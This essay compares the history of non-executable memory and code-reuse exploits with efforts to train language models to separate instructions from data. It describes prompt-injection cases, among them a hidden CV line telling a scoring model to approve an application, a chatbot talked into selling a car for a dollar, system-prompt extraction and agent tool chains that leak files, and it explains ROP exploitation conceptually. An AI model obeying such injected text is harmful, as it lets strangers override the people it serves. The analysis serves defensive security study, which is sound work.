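# Will learned instruction-data separation follow the fate of non-executable memory?

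## The comparison between memory protection and prompts

Non-executable memory is computer memory whose contents the processor will not run as code. It became a standard feature of personal computers in the early 2000s to counter an attack in which someone sent a program more input than it had room for, hid machine code in that input, and got the processor to run it. Non-executable memory blocked this attack, but attackers then learned to run pieces of the program's existing code in an order they chose, instead of supplying their own.

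Large language models have a similar weakness. A model receives its instructions and its data as a single sequence of text, so anyone who controls part of the data can insert instructions into it. Developers now train models to obey text from trusted sources and to treat other text only as information. If the comparison with memory holds, attackers should respond to this training as they did to non-executable memory, by combining instructions, tools and data that the model already trusts.

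### Code and data in one memory

Almost every modern computer follows a design that John von Neumann described in 1945, in which a program's instructions and data sit in the same memory. Both are patterns of bits. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's national computer emergency response team, notes that programmers who inspect memory with a debugging tool have to tell the tool how to interpret the contents, because the memory doesn't record what they represent. A pattern becomes an instruction only when the processor fetches it as one. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a small internal store called the instruction pointer and runs whatever bits are at that address.

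Programs consist of functions, short routines that call one another. When one function calls another, the computer saves the location where the first should resume, called the return address, on the call stack. The call stack is a region of memory that grows with each call and shrinks with each return. When the called function finishes, the processor takes the return address off the stack and loads it into the instruction pointer. The stack usually also holds the function's working variables, close to the return address.

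A buffer overflow exploits that closeness. A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. Suppose a function reserves room for eleven characters and copies in whatever a user types without checking the length (C and C++ leave that check to the programmer). Any extra characters go into neighbouring memory, and a long enough input overwrites the return address. An accidental overwrite usually just crashes the program, but an attacker can choose input that replaces the return address with a usable one.

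Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks, divided such an attack into six steps:

1. A pointer (a stored address) strays outside the object it belongs to.
2. The program writes through that pointer.
3. The write changes a code pointer, such as a return address.
4. The new value is the address of something the attacker wants to run, which means that the attacker has to know where it is.
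5. The function returns and the processor loads the value.
6. The code at that address runs.

In the classic version, the last step ran machine code that the attacker had sent with the input. Non-executable memory acts only at that step. The overflow still happens and the return address still changes, but the processor will not run anything stored in a data area.

The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, relied partly on a stack overflow. Levy's *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* (1996) is one of the best-known public explanations of the technique. In their *Secure by Design Alert* of February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that buffer overflows still regularly lead to compromised systems, and called them "unforgivable defects" because manufacturers have long known how to prevent them.

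### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes by predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) stress that a token gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. They also found that, across the tokenizers of three model families, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts appeared in a sample of 50,000 user messages.

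Information then moves between positions in the text through an operation known as attention. Each position takes in a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it can see. Pant and colleagues write that sum in two parts, so that the origin of each contribution is visible:

update at position c = Σ (trusted j) α(c,j)·v(j) + Σ (untrusted j) α(c,j)·v(j)

Here v(j) is a vector that the model computes from position j, and α(c,j) is the weight on that vector at position c. The sum is split only for the reader's benefit. A standard model computes a single sum, with the same learned matrices for every position, and the positions that determine a refusal or an action use that sum as all other positions do. Any difference in how the model treats a developer's sentence and a stranger's must come from training.

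Developers use tags to mark where text comes from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe everything a model sees as one continuous stream of tokens, which these tags divide into roles. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user role holds the user's requests. Other roles hold the model's replies, its private reasoning, and tool output, such as web pages that software has fetched for it. A role also sets how much authority its text carries. System text outranks user text, the model may act on its own reasoning, and tool output should inform the model without commanding it. Developers train the model to follow this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. But the tags are part of the same stream as the text they label, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)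 treats role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

### Agents and tools

All this matters more once a model can act. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web, sends an email or runs a command. The model only outputs a request to use a tool, and ordinary software called the runtime reads the request and carries it out.

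Their example is a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime assembles a system prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its memory of the user (including where the user lives), the session so far and descriptions of the available tools. It puts this prompt and the user's request in a list of messages and passes the list to the model. The model outputs a call to the weather tool. The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list and passes the longer list back to the model, which then outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent reaches its step limit.

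Every tool result therefore joins the text from which the model chooses its next action. Pirch and colleagues contrast this with an operating system, where programs can run in sequence in a script without access to each other's memory and exchange results only through explicit channels. They found no deliberate isolation of this kind in the four popular open-source agents they examined. Tools called in sequence share one context, so the output of one can influence how the agent uses the next.

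### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison named prompt injection in 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to application developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two.

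In direct injection, the user types the attack. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a person who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) cites a user who got Microsoft's Bing assistant to reveal its system prompt, which its training was supposed to prevent. The victim is generally the company that runs the chatbot.

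Indirect injection reaches the model through content it reads for a user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model complies. The recruiter may never see the line. The same trick is more dangerous with an agent, because a line hidden in a web page or email can trigger tool calls. David C advises designers to assume a worst case in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

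In both forms, the model follows text that had no authority to instruct it, a failure that can be called "instruction injection". The term does not cover attacks in which the text contains no instructions but supplies false information, which the model then uses in carrying out a legitimate instruction. The counterpart in memory is the data-only attack. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of an overflow that changes a variable recording whether the user is an administrator. The attacker gains administrator privileges without changing any of the program's instructions.

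### Where the two sides correspond

Several of these writers trace buffer overflows and prompt injection to one cause. Schneier on Security identifies it as the mixing of data with commands. CERT.at gives an earlier example, the American telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as the conversation, so a customer with the right whistle could operate the exchange. Pant and colleagues take the comparison furthest, matching the two problems part by part, but they use it only as explanation and not in their formal proof.

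| Computer memory | Language model |
|---|---|
| Code and data in shared memory | Instructions and data in a shared embedding space |
| Instruction pointer | Attention |
| One instruction in machine code | One token of the system prompt |
| Data that a user supplied, held in memory | Embeddings of the user's text |
| Attack by buffer overflow | Attack by prompt injection |
| Stack canaries, randomized addresses | Guardrail classifiers, text filters |
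| Non-executable memory | Architectural separation (proposed) |
| Memory-safe languages | Open |

Pant and colleagues leave training out of the row for non-executable memory. They reserve that row for a boundary built into the model's architecture and regard training as a patch on the model's behaviour. Pirch and colleagues describe research on prompt-injection defences as an attempt to give language models their own version of Data Execution Prevention, the usual name for non-executable memory on Windows, though they add that the result is not a robust enforcement boundary. The disagreement comes down to whether one compares purposes or mechanisms. Training has the same purpose as non-executable memory, to stop data from acting as instructions, but it works differently. Hardware enforces the separation in non-executable memory whatever the program computes, while a trained model's learned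 separation is only a tendency in its behaviour.

The difference may be hard to remove. Memory stores instructions and data in the same form, but the processor fetches instructions by one operation and reads data by another, so the hardware has a point at which it can check. David C finds no such point in a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'", and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix for that reason. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparison with SQL injection, in which user input slips into a database query as a command. Programmers ended SQL injection by sending the query and the input separately. That worked because the query language has a grammar that lets software tell commands from content, and English has no such grammar.

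### The argument from history

The forecast that learned separation will go the way of non-executable memory rests on four premises.

1. **Non-executable memory stopped injected code but not the misuse of code already present.** Payer (2017), in *Control-Flow Hijacking*, credits it with eradicating code injection as a route of attack, and says in the same breath that code reuse remained a problem. In a code-reuse attack the overwritten return address leads to existing code: a whole function, or a series of short fragments known as gadgets, which the technique of return-oriented programming chains together. Szekeres and colleagues saw no policy that could stop an attack at this stage, since a program has to be able to run its own valid code.

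2. **Learned separation at best closes the corresponding route, on which a model obeys untrusted text as an instruction.** "At best" grants the training complete success. Even then the model would go on reading web pages and emails, because reading them is its job, and what it read would still shape what it did. The 2026 survey of language-model vulnerabilities describes a mature solution in just these terms: the model could use untrusted content for information, but that content could not change its goals, its permissions or its rules for using tools.

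3. **An agent's trusted instructions, tools and data can be combined to do harm.** Opening a private file is an ordinary act for an agent, and so is sending an email, yet the two in sequence can leak the file. A tool chain of this kind may contain no single call that anyone would forbid. CERT.at sees a precedent in conventional intrusions, where attackers used to bring their own software and later switched to the administrative tools they found on the victim's machine. It expects them next to bring only prompts, for the AI agents already installed there.

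4. **Attackers will therefore turn to reuse, and the protection will raise their costs without ending their attacks.** This is the forecast proper, and it takes its second half from the record of memory defence. Pant and colleagues recount how attackers found a way past each protection in turn, while the protections in combination made attacks substantially more expensive over about three decades. Szekeres and colleagues, writing in 2013 about a problem that was by then more than 30 years old, likewise judged that the deployed defences had made exploitation much harder and that attackers could still defeat all of them.

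The argument depends heavily on the "therefore" in the last premise. Attackers took up code reuse after hardware had blocked the easier route of injecting code. They have a reason to make the same move against language models only if training makes instruction injection harder than reuse, and a boundary that exists only as trained behaviour might not do that. Reuse may also be less reliable against an agent than against a program. A gadget does the same thing every time it runs, whereas Pirch and colleagues observe that the same skill (a written description of how an agent should reach some goal) can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

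## Non-executable memory and the reuse of existing code

The first premise is that non-executable memory stopped injected code but not the misuse of code already present. This premise concerns one particular mechanism, which does less than its name suggests.

### What the processor checks

An operating system divides memory into pages and keeps a table of what a program may do with each page. One bit in a page's entry can mark it as non-executable. AMD calls this the NX bit, for "no execute", Intel calls it XD, and Data Execution Prevention (DEP) on Windows relies on it. If a program tries to run an instruction from a marked page, the processor raises a fault, and the operating system normally shuts the program down.

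The operating system still has to decide which pages to mark. Under the W^X policy, short for "write xor execute", a page may be writable or executable but never both at once. This guarantees that the processor never fetches an instruction from a page the program can currently write to. A program has to write its input somewhere, so input always lands in a writable page, and machine code hidden in the input cannot run from there.

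Non-executable memory does not protect return addresses. They are data on the stack, which must stay writable, so an overflow can still replace one. When the processor loads the altered address, it checks only whether the page there is executable, not whether the programmer intended the jump. Every instruction in the program and its libraries passes this check. An overflow can also still change ordinary variables, so data-only attacks work as before.

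The guarantee also has gaps. A running program can change a page's permissions through the operating system, and some programs need to, such as browsers that translate JavaScript into machine code. The protection also covers only programs for which someone has switched it on. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011) reported in *Q* that Windows 7 enforced DEP only for software marked as compatible. Well-known programs without the mark included Java, QuickTime and the VLC media player.

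### From Burroughs mainframes to Windows

Burroughs mainframes of the 1960s tagged words in memory, and the hardware used the tags to keep data from running as code. The x86 processors in early PCs had no way to mark individual pages as non-executable, so a program could run code from any page it could read.

Programmers first made up for this in software. In 1997 a developer known as Solar Designer released a patch that made the stack non-executable on Linux. Protecting the stack alone was useful because attackers usually put their code there. The PaX project, which began in 2000, extended the protection to the rest of a program's memory, and OpenBSD adopted W^X in 2003. AMD's 64-bit processors brought the NX bit to PCs in the same year, and Intel followed. Microsoft shipped DEP in 2004 in Windows XP Service Pack 2. According to Renert's *DEeP Protection or a Bit of a NiX*, the company designed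 it in response to worms that were spreading through buffer overflows.

Schwartz (2011) explained in the magazine *;login:* that defences of this kind slow a computer down very little, don't require the source code, and give some protection even to programs with serious flaws. But by the time DEP reached Windows, the method for bypassing it was already seven years old.

### Return-to-libc

Solar Designer also published an attack that reuses existing code, on the Bugtraq mailing list in August 1997. The attacker points the return address at a function already in memory, rather than at injected code, and places the arguments it expects on the stack. The function usually came from libc, the standard C library, so the technique became known as return-to-libc. Nearly every Unix program loads libc, which contains functions that ask the operating system to do things such as start another program.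 McDonald showed how to call several functions in a row on SPARC processors in 1999, and Newsham and Nergal showed how to do it on x86 in 2000 and 2001, respectively.

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) explains that AMD, Intel and Microsoft went ahead with W^X because people thought return-to-libc was a much weaker attack than code injection. They believed that an attacker could call one function after another but could not make the sequence branch on a condition, as a real program does. They also believed that the attacker was limited to the functions that the program and its libraries offered, so maintainers might be able to remove the dangerous ones. W^X would have weakened attackers considerably if both beliefs had been true, but Shacham showed that both were false.

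### Fragments linked by returns

Shacham's method, return-oriented programming, doesn't need to call any functions. It uses fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction, which lets an attacker string them together. A return loads the word at the top of the stack into the instruction pointer and moves the stack pointer, the processor's record of where the top is, to the next word. Normally this sends a finished function back to its caller. If an attacker has filled the stack with the addresses of fragments, each return starts the next fragment.

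Suppose that a program happens to contain three such fragments, called TakeValue, TakePlace and Store. TakeValue moves the next word on the stack into register A, a register being a small store inside the processor. TakePlace moves the next word into register B. Store copies the contents of A to the memory location given in B. An attacker who wants to change the program's record of whether the user is an administrator needs five words on the stack:

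| Word on the stack | What happens |
|---|---|
| Location of TakeValue | The vulnerable function "returns" to TakeValue |
| The value "yes" | TakeValue puts it in register A, then returns |
| Location of TakePlace | The processor runs TakePlace |
| Location of the administrator record | TakePlace puts it in register B, then returns |
| Location of Store | Store writes "yes" over the record |

The attacker has supplied three code addresses and two data values, all stored in non-executable memory. The instructions that ran all came from pages marked as executable, so the hardware blocked none of them. The fullest account of the technique, *Return-Oriented Programming* by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012), describes the stack pointer as taking over the role of the instruction pointer. The list on the stack is the program, and the return at the end of each fragment advances the stack pointer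 to the next item.

Both papers use "gadget" for an arrangement of words on the stack that carries out one small operation, including the pointers to the code that performs it. Later writers, such as Schwartz and colleagues, tend to use the word for the code fragment itself.

Conditional branches were the hard part. Ordinary branch instructions change the instruction pointer, but here the program is a list on the stack, so a branch has to change the stack pointer. Shacham turned the outcome of a test into a number, either zero or the distance to jump, and added it to the stack pointer. His gadgets could also load and store data, do arithmetic and logic, and make requests to the operating system.

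Such a set is Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle express any computation. An attacker could now replace any injected code with a list of locations in libc. Removing dangerous functions from the library would not help, because the fragments are not functions.

### Instructions that nobody wrote

Some fragments are the last few instructions of ordinary functions. x86 code contains many more that no programmer or compiler intended, because its instructions vary in length and can begin at any byte. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts in the wrong place can find "dress" inside "address", or "head" across the boundary in "the address". In the same way, a processor that starts one byte late reads a different series of instructions, which is usually valid because x86 assigns a meaning to most combinations of bytes. The common form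 of the return instruction is a single byte, so a fragment can end wherever that byte value occurs.

In one release of libc, Shacham found that the byte that encodes a return instruction appeared 5,483 times in 975,626 bytes of functions, or once in every 178 bytes. Of these, 3,429 were genuine return instructions, and most of the other 2,054 were part of one common kind of addition instruction. A search program that worked backwards from each of these 5,483 bytes catalogued the library in 1.6 seconds. Shacham also considered changing the compiler so that it never produced the byte by accident, but concluded that this would not be enough, because an attacker could still start in the middle of an instruction and run on to a genuine return.

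Shacham conjectured from this one library that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments for arbitrary computation. The attack also works without the unintended instructions that x86 allows, although they make it easier. Roemer and colleagues built a Turing-complete set of gadgets on SPARC, which rules out unintended instructions because every instruction is four bytes long and has to start on a four-byte boundary. They took the gadgets from a C library of about 1.3 megabytes with more than 4,000 function endings. By 2010 other researchers had extended the technique to several more processor families, including the ARM chips used in phones.

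Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that most attackers need very little of this power, and they credit practical code reuse to Solar Designer and his early successors. On Windows and Unix, a short chain of reused code can call the operating system to make a page executable, and injected code then runs as it did before non-executable memory. McDonald had described this in 1999. Computing everything from fragments is of practical interest only on machines where a program cannot change its memory permissions. Their two examples are a voting machine and the iPhone.

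### Automating the search

Shacham's program found the fragments, but he chose among them by hand, and they were awkward to use. Many had side effects that the next fragment had to undo or avoid. The library had no convenient way to multiply, and exclusive-or had to work on one byte at a time. Attacking a different program, or a different version of the same library, would have meant repeating much of this work.

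Researchers soon began to automate return-oriented attacks. In October 2010 the Microsoft Security Response Center's post *The Rapidly Evolving Exploitation Playground* announced a talk on the subject at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference. By then operating systems had also begun to load libraries at random locations, so an attacker could no longer rely on knowing where libc was. The program's own code often stayed at a fixed location, but it gave an attacker far less to reuse. Schwartz and colleagues built Q to find out whether that code was enough for an attack.

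Q works much like a compiler for a processor that lacks some of its instructions. It determines what each fragment does by running it on random inputs to rule out most possibilities, then using a logical proof to confirm the rest. It can therefore recognise fragments that a person might overlook, such as one that copies a number by multiplying it by one and putting the result in another register. If the obvious fragment for a step is missing, Q looks for a combination of others with the same effect.

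Schwartz and colleagues ran Q on the 1,298 programs in a standard directory of one author's Ubuntu machine, leaving out 66 that randomised their own code. For 80% of the programs of at least 20 kilobytes, Q could build a chain that wrote a chosen value to memory or called a function the program already used. For chains that could call any function in libc, Q reached the same success rate only on programs of at least 100 kilobytes.

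These figures count only the chains Q built, and an attacker would still have needed a flaw through which to deliver one. In a second experiment, Schwartz and colleagues tried Q on a variety of public exploits for Windows and Linux programs. It failed on some, but it rebuilt nine to get past both W^X and address randomisation as deployed at the time. Tracing and analysing an exploit took between 40 seconds and a little over six minutes. Q could do nothing against programs whose code was fully randomised, but where some code was not randomised, it automated much of the extra skilled work that W^X had required of attackers.

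### What attackers had to pay

Injected code had been cheap partly because attackers could use it again. Shacham mentions public collections of ready-made code for many platforms and purposes, so an attacker who could overwrite a return address had little left to write. A chain of fragments has to fit the exact code in the victim's memory. Johnson and Miller (2012), two Microsoft security engineers, gave a conference talk that set out the attacker's position as a sum:

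return = (gains per use × opportunities to use) − (cost of finding the flaw + cost of building the exploit)

DEP makes exploits harder to build. An exploit whose author hasn't done the extra work fails on every protected machine, so there are fewer opportunities to use it.

An Internet Explorer flaw that attackers were using in January 2010 shows both effects. According to MSRC's *Reports of DEP being bypassed* (2010), public exploit code worked reliably against Internet Explorer 6, which ran without DEP by default, and every real attack that Microsoft had seen targeted that version. A security company had built an exploit that defeated DEP in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, but had shared it with only a limited number of security vendors and government response teams. On Windows Vista and Windows 7, which also randomised addresses, Microsoft estimated that an exploit would work about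 1% of the time and otherwise crash the browser. DEP alone had not stopped a well-equipped team, though ordinary attackers were still targeting machines that did not use it, and adding randomisation made exploitation much harder.

The skill did spread. That October, Baumgartner (2010) gave a conference talk on Eleonore and Phoenix, two exploit kits sold to criminals with updates and support. The talk covered DEP and address randomisation as obstacles for the kits' makers, along with return-oriented techniques. Yet in 2012 Johnson and Miller cited a count in which 14 of 19 exploits from popular kits failed with DEP switched on. This is probably the best evidence on DEP alone. The makers of most of these exploits had not found it worthwhile to defeat DEP, presumably because enough victims had old or unprotected software, so the count does not show that DEP would have stopped 14 of 19 determined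 attackers.

Other figures from Microsoft cover DEP together with later defences. Johnson and Miller report that 5% of 184 sampled exploits succeeded on Windows 7, and that 89% of the same sample failed on Windows XP with EMET, a free Microsoft toolkit of additional protections. They also note that exploits for fully protected systems existed, including some written for a hacking contest that year. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* reports that attackers had bypassed the combination of DEP and address randomisation in browsers and third-party applications, but that Microsoft knew of no remote exploit that had done so against the services built into Windows.

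Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, found that over several years a growing number of exploits were designed to get round address randomisation. They judged that the difficulty and expense of defeating it together with DEP had "likely been a major factor" in a fall in new exploits. Stack corruption, the class of flaw that includes the classic overflow, fell from 54.2% of exploited remote-code flaws in Microsoft products in 2007 to 5.0% in 2013. That fall is not evidence for DEP, since they suggest it came from compiler checks that detect a damaged stack and better tools for finding such bugs before release.

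Microsoft had an obvious interest in concluding that its defences worked, but professional exploit writers broadly agreed that they made attacks harder. In *Dep and aslr and /gs and so on*, a message to a mailing list for exploit writers, Aitel (2009) estimated that the new protections together raised attackers' costs by one or two orders of magnitude, and told colleagues who despaired of them that "that's just inflation". Threatpost reports a before-and-after comparison by the researcher Mark Dowd, who estimated that an attacker could once get the desired result within a week. By the time of Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 8, the attacker also had to make the program leak information about its memory and then escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised browser can do. Both estimates are rough, and both cover the combined effect of several defences, of which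 non-executable memory was one.

The added difficulty changed who attacked and how. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes a shift over two decades from easily exploited overflows to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, a report on another of Miller's talks that year, Microsoft was fixing more flaws every year, but the number that attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010. Widespread attacks had become the exception. Criminals relied more on tricking people, for instance into opening booby-trapped documents, and many did not use memory attacks at all.

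Attackers had circumvented non-executable memory by 2010, since a capable one could get past it on a machine with no other defence. It still blocked everyone who had not done the extra work, and it forced the rest to depend on knowing where existing code was, which address randomisation could then make harder. How much it contributed by itself is uncertain. The case of Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP suggests that it was a modest obstacle for a skilled attacker, and Q suggests that the obstacle shrank as tools improved.

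The first premise is therefore sound, although "stopped" is a little too strong. Non-executable memory prevented attackers from starting with injected code, but on most systems a short piece of code reuse could switch the protection off and let injected code run. The delay before attackers changed their methods matters as much for the forecast about language models. Solar Designer published return-to-libc in 1997, yet in the count that Johnson and Miller cited 15 years later, most kit exploits still failed against DEP. Attackers had known about reuse for years, but many kept using the easier method while it worked on enough machines.

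## The memory defences that followed code reuse

To carry out a code-reuse attack, an attacker must be able to change an address that the program will jump to and must know where the useful code is. Later defences were meant to prevent one or the other. Their record is the main evidence for the forecast's fourth premise, that protection makes attacks harder without ending them.

Szekeres and colleagues divide memory defences into two groups. Deterministic defences, such as non-executable memory, enforce a rule by halting the program when it is about to break that rule. Probabilistic defences depend on a random value that the attacker doesn't know, so a lucky guess or a leak defeats them. Defences that remove the flaw itself are best treated as a third group, although Szekeres and colleagues count them as deterministic. They act at the first steps of an attack and leave the attacker no stray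 write to exploit, while most of the others act later.

### Canaries and random addresses

A stack canary is a random value that a function places on the stack between its buffers and its return address. Just before returning, the function checks that the value is unchanged. An overflow that runs from a buffer to the return address has to overwrite the canary, and if the attacker doesn't know the value, the check fails and the program stops. The compiler adds the canary and the check automatically. According to Szekeres and colleagues, canaries typically slow a program by less than 1% and cause no compatibility problems, and they came into wide use.

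Canaries protect very little, however. An attacker who can choose where a write lands, for instance through a faulty array index, can skip over the canary, and one who has learned its value can write it back unchanged. Canaries also don't protect function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a function to call later. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and randomised addresses. All six took control through this kind of call, so canaries did not stop them.

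Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which hides the location of existing code, protects more. Full ASLR places a program's own code, libraries, stack and other data at random locations, and an attacker who guesses a location wrong usually crashes the program.

On 32-bit computers, randomisation had too few locations to choose from. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) cites a finding that it provided at most 16 to 20 bits of uncertainty on those machines, or between 65,536 and about a million possibilities. An attacker can try them all against a server that restarts after every crash. Attackers also improved their odds by filling memory with copies of their code, or by overwriting only the last byte or two of an address and leaving the random part unchanged.

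64-bit computers have far more possible memory locations, which makes guessing much harder but does not prevent leaks. In three of the six exploits, the attacker overwrote the recorded length of a piece of text and then read past its end, which revealed addresses. ASLR moves a library as a single block, so one leaked address can reveal the location of everything else in it. Five of the six exploits used scripts that the victim's software ran, so the attack could read an address and build its chain of gadgets while it ran.

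Randomising the addresses of libraries barely slowed programs. Randomising the main program's address as well slowed 32-bit software by about 10%, and in 2013 most Linux distributions still left the main program at a fixed address. The Q tool had exploited this weakness in 2011.

### Control-flow integrity

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, regarded any reliance on secrets as a weakness, because the secrets may leak. They wanted a defence that would hold even if the attacker controlled all of a program's data memory. Their proposal, control-flow integrity (CFI), maps the legitimate paths through the code in advance, in a control-flow graph, and stops the program if it leaves them. Most jumps have a fixed destination and need no check. CFI adds a check before every jump whose destination the program computes as it runs, such as a return or a call through a function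 pointer.

The checks rely on labels. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts a list by calling either a "less than" or a "greater than" comparison, depending on the requested order. Both comparison functions carry the same label. Before the sorting function calls either one, the added code checks that the destination has that label. An attacker who has overwritten the pointer to the comparison function can swap one comparison for the other, but the check stops the program if the destination lacks the label.

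This works only if the labels occur nowhere else in the code, the program cannot change its own code, and it cannot run data as code. The last condition is non-executable memory. Without it, an attacker could write code with the right label into a data area and jump there. The defence against code reuse therefore still needed non-executable memory, even though attackers could get round non-executable memory on its own.

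Abadi and colleagues examined several well-known exploits by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped nearly all of them. The exceptions were attacks like the Nimda worm, which made software misread an input, such as a web address, and launch a dangerous program by a legitimate path. On standard benchmarks, programs with CFI took 16% longer to run on average and 45% longer in the worst case.

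Later designers loosened the rule partly because of this overhead and partly because an exact graph requires analysing the whole program at once, which is difficult when libraries come from different sources. A very coarse version might use one label for the start of every function and another for every place a function can return to. Abadi and colleagues expected even this to provide significant guarantees, but Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2014) argued in *Stitching the Gadgets* that coarse versions were ineffective against return-oriented programming.

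Designers usually reported the percentage of possible jump destinations they had eliminated, which hid the problem. In 2015 Carlini, Barresi and colleagues pointed out in *Control-Flow Bending* that eliminating 99% of the destinations in ten megabytes of code still leaves 100,000, and an attacker needs only a handful of gadgets. They showed that a representative coarse design failed to protect even a tiny test program.

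They also considered the strictest fixed graph that would still let a program work, in which a path is legal only if some legitimate run uses it. Nobody knows how to build such a graph for real software, but they assumed that one existed and that the attacker could write anything to memory at a single moment. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six real programs they examined.

Returns were part of the weakness. If a program calls a function from fifty places, a fixed graph has to let the function return to any of the fifty, although only one is correct at any moment. A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of the return addresses and comparing the two at every return. When Carlini and colleagues added a protected shadow stack to their ideal CFI, attackers could no longer run arbitrary code in three of the six programs.

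Software shadow stacks had to trade safety for speed. Szekeres and colleagues built one that slowed programs by about 5%, but an attacker could also overwrite its second copy of each return address. An older design that locked and unlocked the copy around each write made programs ten times slower. Special hardware could avoid this trade-off, but Abadi and colleagues (2005) and Szekeres and colleagues (2013) thought it unrealistic to count on new processor features. In 2020, Intel began selling processors with built-in shadow stacks that ordinary write instructions cannot change. Function pointers still need a separate defence, because a shadow stack protects only returns.

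### Attacks that stay on the permitted path

Data-only attacks get past all these controls without breaking any of their rules. Suppose that a server handles each request in three steps:

1. Look up the user, and set the variable *level* to 0 for a guest or 1 for a member of staff.
2. Copy the user's request into a buffer.
3. If *level* is 1, send the confidential file. Otherwise, refuse.

Step 2 doesn't check the length of the request, and *level* is stored next to the buffer. A guest sends a request that is slightly too long, which changes *level* from 0 to 1, and the server sends the file.

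The guest has not altered any return address or function pointer, so the shadow stack matches the real one. Both outcomes of step 3 are in the control-flow graph because the server needs both, and the instructions run in the same order as they would for a member of staff. Even perfect CFI checks only that order, so it does not detect the attack. The canary is intact because the overflow stopped before reaching it. ASLR makes little difference because the guest needs to know only that *level* comes right after the buffer, not where the two are in memory.

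Chen and colleagues set out to show that such attacks were practical at a time when most people thought them rare in real software. They used publicly known flaws to attack file-transfer, web and remote-login servers. They changed four kinds of data: configuration settings, user identities, input that had already passed a safety check, and the results of decisions such as whether a password was correct. Each attack gave them the same privileges as taking over the program's control flow would have.

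The file-transfer server they attacked, for example, briefly took on administrator rights for certain operations, then used a stored user number to return to the user's own rights. After they changed that number to the administrator's, the server kept its administrator rights. In a remote-login server, they changed the variable that recorded whether the user had logged in. They had to switch off the server's check for damaged messages for that test, though someone else had already published a way to satisfy it.

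These attacks were harder to build than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues had to understand each server in detail, and they failed against the mail program Sendmail because they did not know it well enough. Many promising variables were useless because the program had already finished using them when the flaw occurred, or set them afterwards. This suggested an easy defence: keeping sensitive values in memory for as short a time as possible. The attack on the remote-login server would have failed if the program had reset the targeted variable on each pass through the login routine.

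Chen and colleagues expected that attackers would not bother with data-only attacks until defences had closed the easier routes. The fourth premise rests on the same reasoning about a different kind of attack, so data-only attacks are a second precedent for the forecast about language models.

The attacks of 2005 changed only a few values each. In 2016, Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* that data-only attacks can be Turing-complete, as return-oriented programming is. The gadgets in these attacks are ordinary operations on the program's legitimate path, such as copying a value, adding two numbers or following a pointer. By corrupting the pointers these operations use, the attacker decides which data they act on. The attacker also needs a loop that contains the memory flaw. On each pass, new input sets up the next operation, so the program carries out a computation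 of the attacker's choice.

Hu and colleagues found 7,518 such gadgets and 5,052 suitable loops in nine programs. Eight of the programs had gadgets for arbitrary computation, but the researchers confirmed in only two that they could chain them this way. They found the gadgets automatically, but building a working attack still took considerable manual effort.

They completed three attacks, all with ASLR and non-executable memory switched on. The first made a file-transfer server follow a series of pointers to its own private encryption key and send the key out. ASLR did not help, because the server looked up each random address itself. The second used more than 700 exchanges to turn the server into a machine that took commands from the attacker. The third made protected code writable, which broke one of the conditions CFI depends on and let the attackers take over the program's control flow.

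Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019) judged in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* that defenders had not adequately addressed the threat, and Chong (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*.

### The cost of protecting all data

A defence against data-only attacks can't concentrate on return addresses and function pointers, since almost any variable might matter to security. Szekeres and colleagues collected the slowdowns that designers had reported for their defences by 2013:

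| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst case | Widely used in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| ASLR without moving the main program | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| ASLR for the whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Shadow stack, in software | 5% | 12% | No |
| CFI | 16% | 45% | No |
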